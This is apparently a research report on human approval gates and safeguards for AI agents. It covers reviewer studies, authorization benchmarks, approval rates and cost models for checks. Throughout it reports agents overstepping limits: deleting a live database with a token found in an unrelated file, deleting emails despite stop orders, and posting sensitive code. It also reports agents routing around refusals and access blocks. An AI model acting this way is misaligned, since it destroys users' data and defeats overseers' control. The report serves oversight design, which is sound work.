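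For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that combined such a list with the agent's assumptions and linked each item to the relevant text or screenshot. Each participant judged eight finished answers, four with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Their overall accuracy barely changed, at 77.1% (37 of 48) with the new display and 72.9% (35 of 48) with the ordinary one.

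The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants no longer rejecting correct answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale, but the size of that increase is very uncertain because there were so few cases.

The display may have encouraged the false confidence, because it put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent assessed as met, even when the assessment was wrong. This primes the reviewer, as most of the hospital double checks did. The Consent Ledger gives no verdict and takes its facts from a recorder that the agent cannot alter. Volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log, but the study was too small to show that these design choices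 caused the difference.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, found that participants' confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but not the ones that would have exposed the defect. A gate that records only whether the reviewer opened the files or ran a test could therefore pass someone who had checked the wrong thing.

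### When to interrupt

People cannot check every step carefully, so a designer has to decide which steps to ask about. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem of saving time. An early check can catch an error before the agent builds on it, but every check takes time.

They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When the final result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, searched step by step for the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from there. The model adds up the time this takes. If the user has verified everything so far and next checks after step j, the expected time is

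time to check + Σ P(first error at step m) × (time to find and correct it + time to redo steps m to j) + expected time for the rest of the task.

The sum runs over the steps since the last check. If every step succeeds with probability p, the first error comes at the m-th of these steps with probability p^(m−1) × (1 − p). A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total.

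In the experiment's shopping task, an agent fills an online cart in eight steps. Each step takes 20 seconds and has an 87.5% chance of success, so the chance that all eight succeed is 0.875⁸, or about 34%. If the agent makes an error at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo steps 2 to 8, which takes 140 seconds. If the user checks after step 4, the agent must redo only steps 2 to 4, which takes 60 seconds. The earlier check therefore saves 80 seconds, minus the time the check takes. If the error comes at step 8, the check after step 4 saves nothing.

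Zhou and colleagues tested the model's schedules on 48 people supervising simulated agents. Intermediate checks reduced the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds. As the model predicts, most of the benefit came from tasks with early errors. Intermediate checks reduced the total time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks.

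The model assumes that a person who checks a step will recognize whether it is correct. This assumption failed in 5 of 40 trials even among the eight people in the initial study, and Grunde-McLaughlin's participants accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. If a user checks a step and misses an error, the model will not direct them to check it again. Participants in the experiment also had reason to expect errors, since six of each person's seven trials contained one.

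A more basic problem with using the schedule for irreversible actions is that the user checks steps after the agent has taken them, which works for a shopping cart but not for a payment or a permanent deletion. The formula assumes that the agent can redo any wrong step in a known amount of time. If it cannot, the check has to come just before the action, however reliable the agent usually is. Zhou and colleagues count only time, but they suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions as a future extension.

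### Whether agents ask before overstepping

Many agents decide for themselves when to consult the user, so the user has no chance to refuse an action if the agent doesn't ask. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) measures how often agents exceed what the user has authorized when nothing prevents them.

Researchers from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and developed 286 test tasks from them. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what would count as finishing and which actions the user had not authorized. In one task, the user asks the agent to work out why a program will not compile and lets it consult an online forum. One agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reported the correct fix. It finished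 the task but exceeded its authority, because the user had not allowed it to post.

Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three different agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best of the 24 combinations to 26.6% for the worst. Overall, it was almost the same at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low (19.3%).

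In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause direct harm, such as losing data or money, and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that chance could explain. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%), such as vague instructions or a forbidden shortcut that was quicker than the permitted route, than when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6%). SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an example from a related study of coding agents, in which Claude Code deleted the only copy of a live system's credentials while cleaning up files.

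The researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the 19.2% is not a rate for everyday work. Anthropic reports incidents in fewer than 0.01% of the Mythos 5.1 completions (single model responses) it monitored, and in these too the model was trying to finish the user's task. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one task can involve hundreds of completions and monitoring counts only the incidents it detects.

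#### Asking and staying within bounds

Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of Zhang and colleagues' runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of these runs and in 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after adjustment for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and subject area (odds ratio 0.60, 95% interval 0.48 to 0.75). These figures imply that about three-quarters of the oversteps happened in runs where the agent did not consult the user. A gate that relies on the agent to ask would not have been triggered in those runs.

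The difference doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because some tasks may both invite a question and make the limits clearer. The user was also simulated by a language model that had a list of the forbidden actions and instructions to refuse any that the agent proposed. Real users are much less dependable. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer than one dangerous command in seven, so an agent that asks an inattentive user may get permission for the wrong action.

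#### Instructions to ask for confirmation

A developer can instruct an agent to ask for approval more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models with and without a confirmation policy, instructions that list when the agent must get the user's approval, such as before a purchase. The tests simulate office software such as email and sales tools. OpenAI made them difficult by using ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items, but always left a safe way to finish. The table gives the percentage of unwanted outcomes for the new model, GPT-6 Astra, and an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol.

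| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data disclosure | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy reduced Sol's unauthorized transactions by about 80%. It made less difference to Astra, which rarely made unauthorized transactions even without the policy. The policy may work best for purchases because an agent can easily recognize that it is about to buy something. An agent that does not recognize that a file contains private data has no reason to ask before sending it, which might explain why the policy did not reduce Astra's disclosures.

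Even with the policy, Astra made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of these difficult tests. The policy is only text that the model reads, so unlike a gate in the payment service, it cannot stop an agent that pays without asking.

The results with no destructive actions are encouraging, but they do not rule out rare failures or failures in other settings. In June 2026, Anthropic assessed a different model, Mythos 5, and found that it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

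### What agents do after a refusal

A gate also has to stop agents from getting around a refusal. OpenAI tested this by starting agents at the point where Auto-review had just blocked an action and told them not to try anything similar. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs. It usually retried a similar command, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a poorly configured version of the gate. Astra neither retried similar commands nor exploited such gaps.

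Agents were less likely to stop at obstacles in the systems they were working with, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of these runs, and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without the other safeguards in its products, many of which would plausibly have stopped the workarounds. OpenAI has since released newer models, described in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so these rates may be out of date.

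Such workarounds succeed if the agent has another way to perform the action, as it did through Railway's API in the PocketOS deletion. A person who meets an "access denied" error may give up or ask a colleague for access, but an agent can try dozens of alternatives in a few minutes.

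## Usage records and incidents from deployed agents

Experimenters decide when a dangerous command appears, so their results cannot show how often agents cause damage in ordinary work. Companies that run agents can count their users' answers to confirmation prompts, and users publish accounts of what went wrong.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many users approve by reflex, although it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

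That concession matters because the approval rate depends mostly on how many requests deserve approval. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses only those five and approves 99.5% of all requests. A reviewer who approves every safe request and 86% of the dangerous ones, the rate among the 1,053 testers, approves 99.9%. The two approval rates differ by less than half a percentage point, even though the second reviewer lets most of the dangerous requests through.

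Users who approve 97% of requests refuse 30 in every 1,000. If only five of those 1,000 requests are dangerous, most refusals must have other reasons, such as disagreement about how to do the work. The approval rate therefore can't show whether users are paying attention. To measure that, someone has to identify the dangerous requests and count how many of them users approved.

Users rejected 39% of plans, which shows that they are willing to disagree with the agent. But they would probably reject plans more often than commands even if they read both with equal care. A plan covers a whole task and gives them more to disagree with, while a request to run a project's tests leaves little to dispute. Rejecting a plan may also just mean asking for a change.

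### Rules and modes that skip the prompt

People's efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence that they find prompts a burden. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. Because a Python program can also delete files, a rule for Python allows almost anything in practice. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings with one click, whereas these rules prevent future prompts from appearing.

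About 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command at least once. The share of sessions is a better guide to normal practice. Permission checks are bypassed from the start in 25% of interactive sessions, though a few heavy users could account for many of those.

Bypassing the checks can be reasonable when an agent runs in a container with no valuable data or passwords, because little can be lost. Anthropic's figures do not separate these sessions from those in which the agent could reach a live system.

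The rules also make the 97% harder to interpret, because it covers only the prompts that still appear. The rules remove prompts for many routine commands, so the remaining prompts should be riskier on average, and careful users should refuse more of them. But the people least willing to read prompts may have turned them off, which would leave the more careful users in the count.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

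Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured harm, from 0 for a fully reversible change in the user's own workspace to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company; deleting rows from a live database scored 7. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

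Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode produced 63 sessions with serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. The systems could flag more auto-mode sessions if, for example, they flagged every session with a blocked command. Anthropic does not report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

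Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode did not become the default until August. People who work on live systems may have preferred to approve each action themselves, which would give manual sessions more opportunities for serious damage. Selection could also make manual approval look safer by comparison, because people use auto mode for longer tasks and longer sessions have more chances to go wrong. The grading model may also have been wrong about what some users wanted.

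The result is in the same direction as that of the experiment on testers, which did not have these selection problems. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the figures do not show that auto mode cuts serious harm by a factor of 2.6.

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In another, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In the third, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control.

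The company selected these examples, and even a full count of blocks would be as ambiguous as a count of approvals. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, but this figure does not measure how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

### What practitioners say they do

Usage logs record people's answers but not their reasons. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, usually for 30 to 45 minutes. They used the interviews to write a survey, which 115 practitioners completed; 107 of them answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, online forums and social media, so people with strong views on agents may be overrepresented.

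| Survey answer | Share of the 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Refuses to give blanket permission | 22.4% |
| Checks requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Checks unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Would never let an agent delete files | 23.4% |

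Most respondents describe checking routine requests quickly and risky ones carefully, but several interviewees admitted that they did not always manage it. One had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

People may also be worse at reviewing requests than they think. Most of Anthropic's testers, for example, approved an openly dangerous command. In a survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful, but Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher because people have to notice the change and admit it. A survey also can't count the risky requests that people failed to recognize as risky.

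Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference. A system that learned from past answers could give an agent more freedom because its user had approved actions while tired or facing a deadline. They recommend that prompts state whether and how an action can be undone, and that actions that cannot be undone require an extra confirmation.

Asking users to write rules in advance has not worked well either. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When participants could set standing rules, they set most of them to "ask", which postponed the decision until the action came up. These rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review them. Most of the overreaching actions went ahead because a person explicitly approved them.

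Refusals can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method complied with the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file may not mind if it finishes the task without the password, but may object strongly if it gets the password elsewhere.

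### Reports of damaged files

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub pages where users report software problems. Of the 290, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 identify a weakness without showing that it caused damage. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all the reports and checked its labels.

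Inadequate user review was among the causes in 105 reports, or 36%. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without individual approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information, and six reports involved both problems. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains, and even a careful reading of the prompt would not reveal that code.

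The software that runs the agents contributed to 218 reports, more than the users did. In 77 of these, the agent's shell provided a way around restrictions on its other tools. For example, an agent that could not delete a file with its built-in tool could delete it with the shell command `rm`. Software makers try to prevent this by blocking `rm`, but a Python program can still delete the file. Strict limits can also lead users to disable them. One user turned off an agent's delete protection so that it could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

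Among reports that showed whether the user could recover from the harm, 40% described harm that was unrecoverable, 29% harm that took substantial effort to fix and 31% harm that was easy to fix. People are more likely to report a lost project than a file they restored in a minute, so these are not rates for agents in general. Like accident investigations, the reports also leave out the bad commands that users refused.

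#### Reviewing effects instead of commands

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that shows users what a command did instead of asking them to predict its effects. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the original files until the user reviews and accepts them. The agent cannot accept its own changes. After each command, the agent receives a list of the effects and can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a protected file.

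In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other three, the agents kept the changes because they seemed to fit the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without it, and interrupted the user less often.

The final review still depends on the user's attention, although an unread list does no harm until the user accepts it. YoloFS also covers only files on the user's computer. If an agent asks another company's server to delete something, only that company can delay or reverse the deletion.

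### PocketOS: one token and one request

The PocketOS deletion happened on a server of that kind. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes the following steps:

1. On Friday, April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which is used for testing.
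2. The agent found that some credentials did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request with this token. Railway accepted it and immediately deleted the volume, which held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds.

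When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A language model's later account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but this one fits the events.

According to Crane, Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's project rules should both have kept the agent from taking destructive actions. Both worked only if the same model followed them, so they were not independent safeguards.

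#### The token

Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token to certain actions, environments or resources. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, wrote that customers could limit a token to one project or environment, but that the process for creating a token did not make this option obvious. The token in this case gave access to everything in the account.

Limiting the token to a single project might not have helped. If the domains belonged to the live service, the token would have needed access to the live project, which also contained the database. A token that could change domains but not delete volumes would have prevented the deletion regardless of which project contained the database.

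#### Recovery

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive publicly within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the rental companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

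Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive connecting with Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Most of the two days had passed before Crane reached someone who could restore it.

Railway then extended the dashboard's 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and Abdelwahab says it now also delays the deletion of backups. If these delays had been in place, Crane could have cancelled the deletion on Friday afternoon without help from Railway's staff.

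Crane asked for a different kind of confirmation, one that an agent cannot complete by itself. Among other things, he suggested requiring the user to type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. But an agent can type a name it already has, and if it manages the user's email, it may be able to approve the deletion there too. A text message would be more independent of the agent. Crane had not asked for any deletion, so a message about one would probably have surprised him, as the unexpected dialog box surprised Norman.

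#### A command reserved for humans

Railway now blocks AI agents from running `railway volume files delete`, which removes a file from a volume. Its documentation lists no such restriction on `railway volume delete`, which removes an entire volume. That command has an option to skip its confirmation, though it also accepts a two-factor code, which an agent could not supply without access to the user's phone or code generator.

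One possible reason Railway guards a single file more closely than a whole volume is that it can restore a deleted volume for 48 hours but may not be able to restore a deleted file. The restriction works only if Railway's software recognizes that an agent is running the command, and it covers only that command. An agent that can log in to the server over SSH, a standard way to control a remote computer, could presumably delete the same file with `rm`.

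### Summer Yue's inbox: an instruction that got lost

At PocketOS, the agent used a route whose only gate was the token. Two months earlier, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, had relied on an instruction alone as a gate. She asked OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It began deleting her emails anyway.

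The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 PM she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. One of its commands referred to moving emails to the trash, so she may have been able to recover some of them.

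Yue explained that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to fit within the model's text limit. Compaction removed the instruction to wait.

Yue called this a "rookie mistake", according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). However, testing the agent on a small inbox first was reasonable. Those tests could not have revealed the fault, no matter how many succeeded, because a small inbox would never trigger compaction. A ground test of SpaceShipTwo's feather would have been misleading for a similar reason.

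Zhong and colleagues found that agents failed to follow instructions in 56 of their 290 reports. The agent ignored an instruction in 38 of these, and compaction had removed an instruction from the agent's context in 28, with some reports involving both. A better model may ignore fewer instructions, but it still can't follow those that compaction has removed.

A limit on the agent's access to the mailbox would have survived compaction. Yue wanted only suggestions, which require permission to read email but not to delete it. Her attempts to stop the agent had the same weakness as her original instruction, because both were messages that the agent had to act on. Shutting down the program on the computer did not depend on the agent.

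### The Amazon outage

In December 2025, a problem in one region disrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to four unnamed people cited by the newspaper. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report and Amazon's response.

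Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured access role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption was brief and that no customers had contacted the company about it. It also rejected the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS.

Amazon did not deny that the engineer had used an AI tool, but called its involvement a coincidence. The company told The Decoder that Kiro by default asks for authorization before taking any action, and that users can configure which actions it may take. The authorization prompt did not prevent the outage, but neither account establishes whether Kiro asked and the engineer approved, or whether the engineer had configured it not to ask.

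The argument over blame makes little difference to the choice of gate. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, and a role without permission to delete it would have stopped both the person and the agent. An agent working with an engineer's permissions may use some the engineer has never needed and has forgotten, so excess access is riskier than when only the engineer had it.

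Amazon now requires peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers use. According to the Financial Times, the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. The hospital results on double checks are a reason to be cautious about this remedy. A colleague would probably approve a request that mentioned only access to repair Cost Explorer, but would have a much better reason to refuse if it also showed that the repair begins by deleting the environment.

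## Calculating what a second step prevents

Amazon's peer review takes up engineers' time on every change, including the many that are harmless. A check of this kind is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that an action is harmful, d is the chance that the check stops a harmful action, L is the loss from a harmful action, and c is the average cost of checking one action. That cost includes the trouble caused by refusing good actions.

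### A payment example

Suppose a company's agent pays invoices. One payment in 1,000 goes to the wrong payee, and each wrong payment loses $5,000. An employee who costs the company $54 an hour spends 20 seconds reviewing each payment, which costs $0.30. The employee also refuses one good payment in 200, and each refusal costs $20 to sort out, which adds $0.10 per payment. The total cost per payment, c, is $0.40.

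Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. An employee who did as well would prevent 0.001 × 0.17 × $5,000 = $0.85 of losses per payment, about twice the cost of checking. After 50 or more prompts, the testers stopped about 5%. At that rate the employee would prevent only $0.25 of losses per payment, which is less than the check costs.

The company could instead ask for approval only when a payment is large enough. The break-even loss is c ÷ (p × d), which is about $2,350 at 17% and $8,000 at 5%, assuming that large payments go wrong as often as small ones. Asking less often might also keep the employee's rate closer to 17%.

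An automatic check takes few resources to run, so its refusals of good actions matter more. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped. The fast first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the oversteps. Requiring both stages to flag an action before blocking it cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

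If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, using the first stage alone would block about 780 more harmless actions for each additional dangerous one it stopped. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry once. If each retry costs ten cents, using the first stage alone would save money whenever a dangerous action cost more than about $78.

Besides causing retries, false alarms can return the user to answering prompts, because auto mode goes back to manual approval after 20 blocks in a session. With false alarms at 8.5%, an average session would reach that limit after about 235 actions, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%.

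### Two checks with a shared weakness

If two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, both miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Common-cause failures make the true figure higher. Reliability engineers usually estimate them with the beta-factor model, which Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, describes in lecture slides. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. If each check misses a harmful action with probability m, the chance that both miss it is about

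βm + ((1 − β)m)²

The first term covers cases in which a shared cause defeats both checks. The second covers cases in which both checks fail for separate reasons. With m = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the result is 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264, or 2.64%.

| β | Two checks both miss | Three checks all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1.81% | 1.07% |
| 0.2 | 2.64% | 2.05% |
| 0.5 | 5.25% | 5.01% |

A third check helps a great deal if the misses are independent, but hardly at all if half of them have a shared cause. Jones (2025) argues in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that no amount of redundancy in NASA's systems can reduce the total failure probability below that of the common causes. Jones estimates that these typically account for a tenth of failures. According to Rausand, a checklist in an international safety standard gives a share of 1% to 10% for sensors. These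 figures describe hardware, but β, the share of failures with a common cause, could be much higher for people or language models that approve an agent's actions.

Rausand distinguishes the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, the similarity that exposes several components to that cause. At Citigroup, the root cause was a missing data feed, and the coupling factor was that two safeguards relied on that feed. Common coupling factors include shared software, staff, procedures and location. If two managers approve a payment from the same agent-written summary, their reliance on that summary is also a coupling factor, which opening the original invoice would remove.

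The model understates the benefit of such improvements because it keeps m fixed when β changes. Removing a shared cause therefore appears to create more independent failures, when the check should fail less often. If β is 0.2 and the company removes the shared cause, m falls from 0.1 to 0.08, and both checks miss 0.64% of harmful actions, rather than the 1% the model gives by keeping m at 0.1.

People sometimes multiply the miss rates as if the errors were unrelated. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) considers a laboratory researcher who notices 80% of hazards and an AI system that notices 70%. Multiplying their miss rates gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so together they would catch 94%. But the same two accuracies are compatible with any total from 80%, if the system notices nothing the researcher missed, to 100%, if it notices everything the researcher missed. Radpour argues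 that the errors should be largely unrelated because software does not get tired, but acknowledges that they become related when people defer to the system. The argument is plausible for lapses of attention, but less so for hazards that are hard for anyone to recognize.

### What the testers would have added to the classifier

This dependence can be measured in Anthropic's study because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. Testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have been expected to stop about 16, or 13.6%. Because six is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, which is still below 13.6%.

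The beta-factor model does not fit this case well, because it assumes similar checks and these missed 11% and 86% of the commands. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that allows for different miss rates, m₁ and m₂:

chance that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the misses, from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for identical ones. The testers and the classifier missed 110 of the same commands, which gives a ρ of about 0.09. Even with this weak correlation, the testers stopped about 10 fewer commands than the 16 they would have stopped if the misses were unrelated. Stopping all 16 would still have raised the combined total only from 89.0% to 90.5%, because the testers missed so many commands.

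A reviewer with the testers' habits would therefore have added little. Suppose an automatic check as good as the classifier had first screened the payments in the payment example. Only about one in 9,000 of the remaining payments would be wrong. An employee who stopped 5% of the wrong payments would prevent about 3 cents of losses per payment, at a cost of 40 cents.

However, nobody ran the two checks in series. Testers who saw only the commands the classifier allowed might have read less carefully because they trusted it, or more carefully because there were fewer prompts.

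The result also may not hold for careful reviewers. A reviewer who stopped 80% of the actions the classifier missed would raise the total stopped to about 98%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined from real sessions, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The user knows what the request meant, but a paid tester in an unfamiliar project may not. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

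#### A second model as the reviewer

A company could instead use a second language model, ideally from another developer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

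Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models both accept a false claim. In one test, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but cut the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another test, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs. Reading the models' judgments more accurately helped more. With m = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the beta-factor model gives a similar result. Halving β reduces joint misses from 2.64% to 1.81%, while halving m reduces them to 1.16%. On this evidence, a company should choose the second model mainly for its accuracy.

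### Rare dangers are easier to miss

A first check makes harmful actions rarer among the actions a person reviews. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets when half the displays contained one, but only 40% when a tenth did. False alarms also fell, from 2% of empty displays to 0.4%.

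As a result, d falls along with p. In 1,000 displays, people would find 290 of 500 targets when targets are common and 40 of 100 when they are rarer, so a fifth as many targets leads to about a seventh as many finds. A company that estimates d in a test full of harmful requests will therefore overestimate the share its reviewers catch in ordinary work.

Mind wandering may explain much of the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, rarity explained little about the missed targets beyond what mind wandering already explained. The measure of mind wandering relies on people's own reports, and Dewis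 and colleagues still think rarity has some direct effect.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that forcing people to wait before answering has not eliminated the low-prevalence effect, and that studies of using two searchers disagree. They instead scattered 50 extra targets among 250 ordinary searches, or grouped extra searches in the middle, and told people whether they had answered correctly. Both methods helped people find more of the real targets. A later experiment showed that planted targets mainly help people find real targets that look like them.

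Airport security projects images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. A company could similarly plant fake dangerous requests among its agent's approval prompts, as Anthropic did once per tester. The fake requests would have to resemble the mistakes the agent really makes. Adding 50 for every 250 real requests would increase reviewing time by 20%. Finding a letter is much simpler than judging a command, so there is little reason to expect the percentages to carry over.

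### Confirmations compared with delay windows

A delay window gives people more time to notice a mistake than a confirmation does, but it helps only if someone notices in time and cancelling prevents the loss. For a delay window, d is the product of the probabilities of these two events.

To illustrate the first, suppose that someone notices half of all mistakes of some kind within a time h, half of the rest within another h, and so on. The chance that someone notices a mistake within a window of length w is then 1 − 2^(−w/h). The times in the table are made up, but they show how much this chance depends on the kind of mistake.

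| Mistake | Half come to light within | Window | Noticed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a live database | 6 hours | 48 hours | 99.6% |
| Deleting an old archive | 90 days | 48 hours | 1.5% |
| Deleting an old archive | 90 days | 30 days | 21% |
| Paying the wrong supplier | 10 days | 1 day | 7% |
| Paying the wrong supplier | 10 days | None, payment is instant | 0% |

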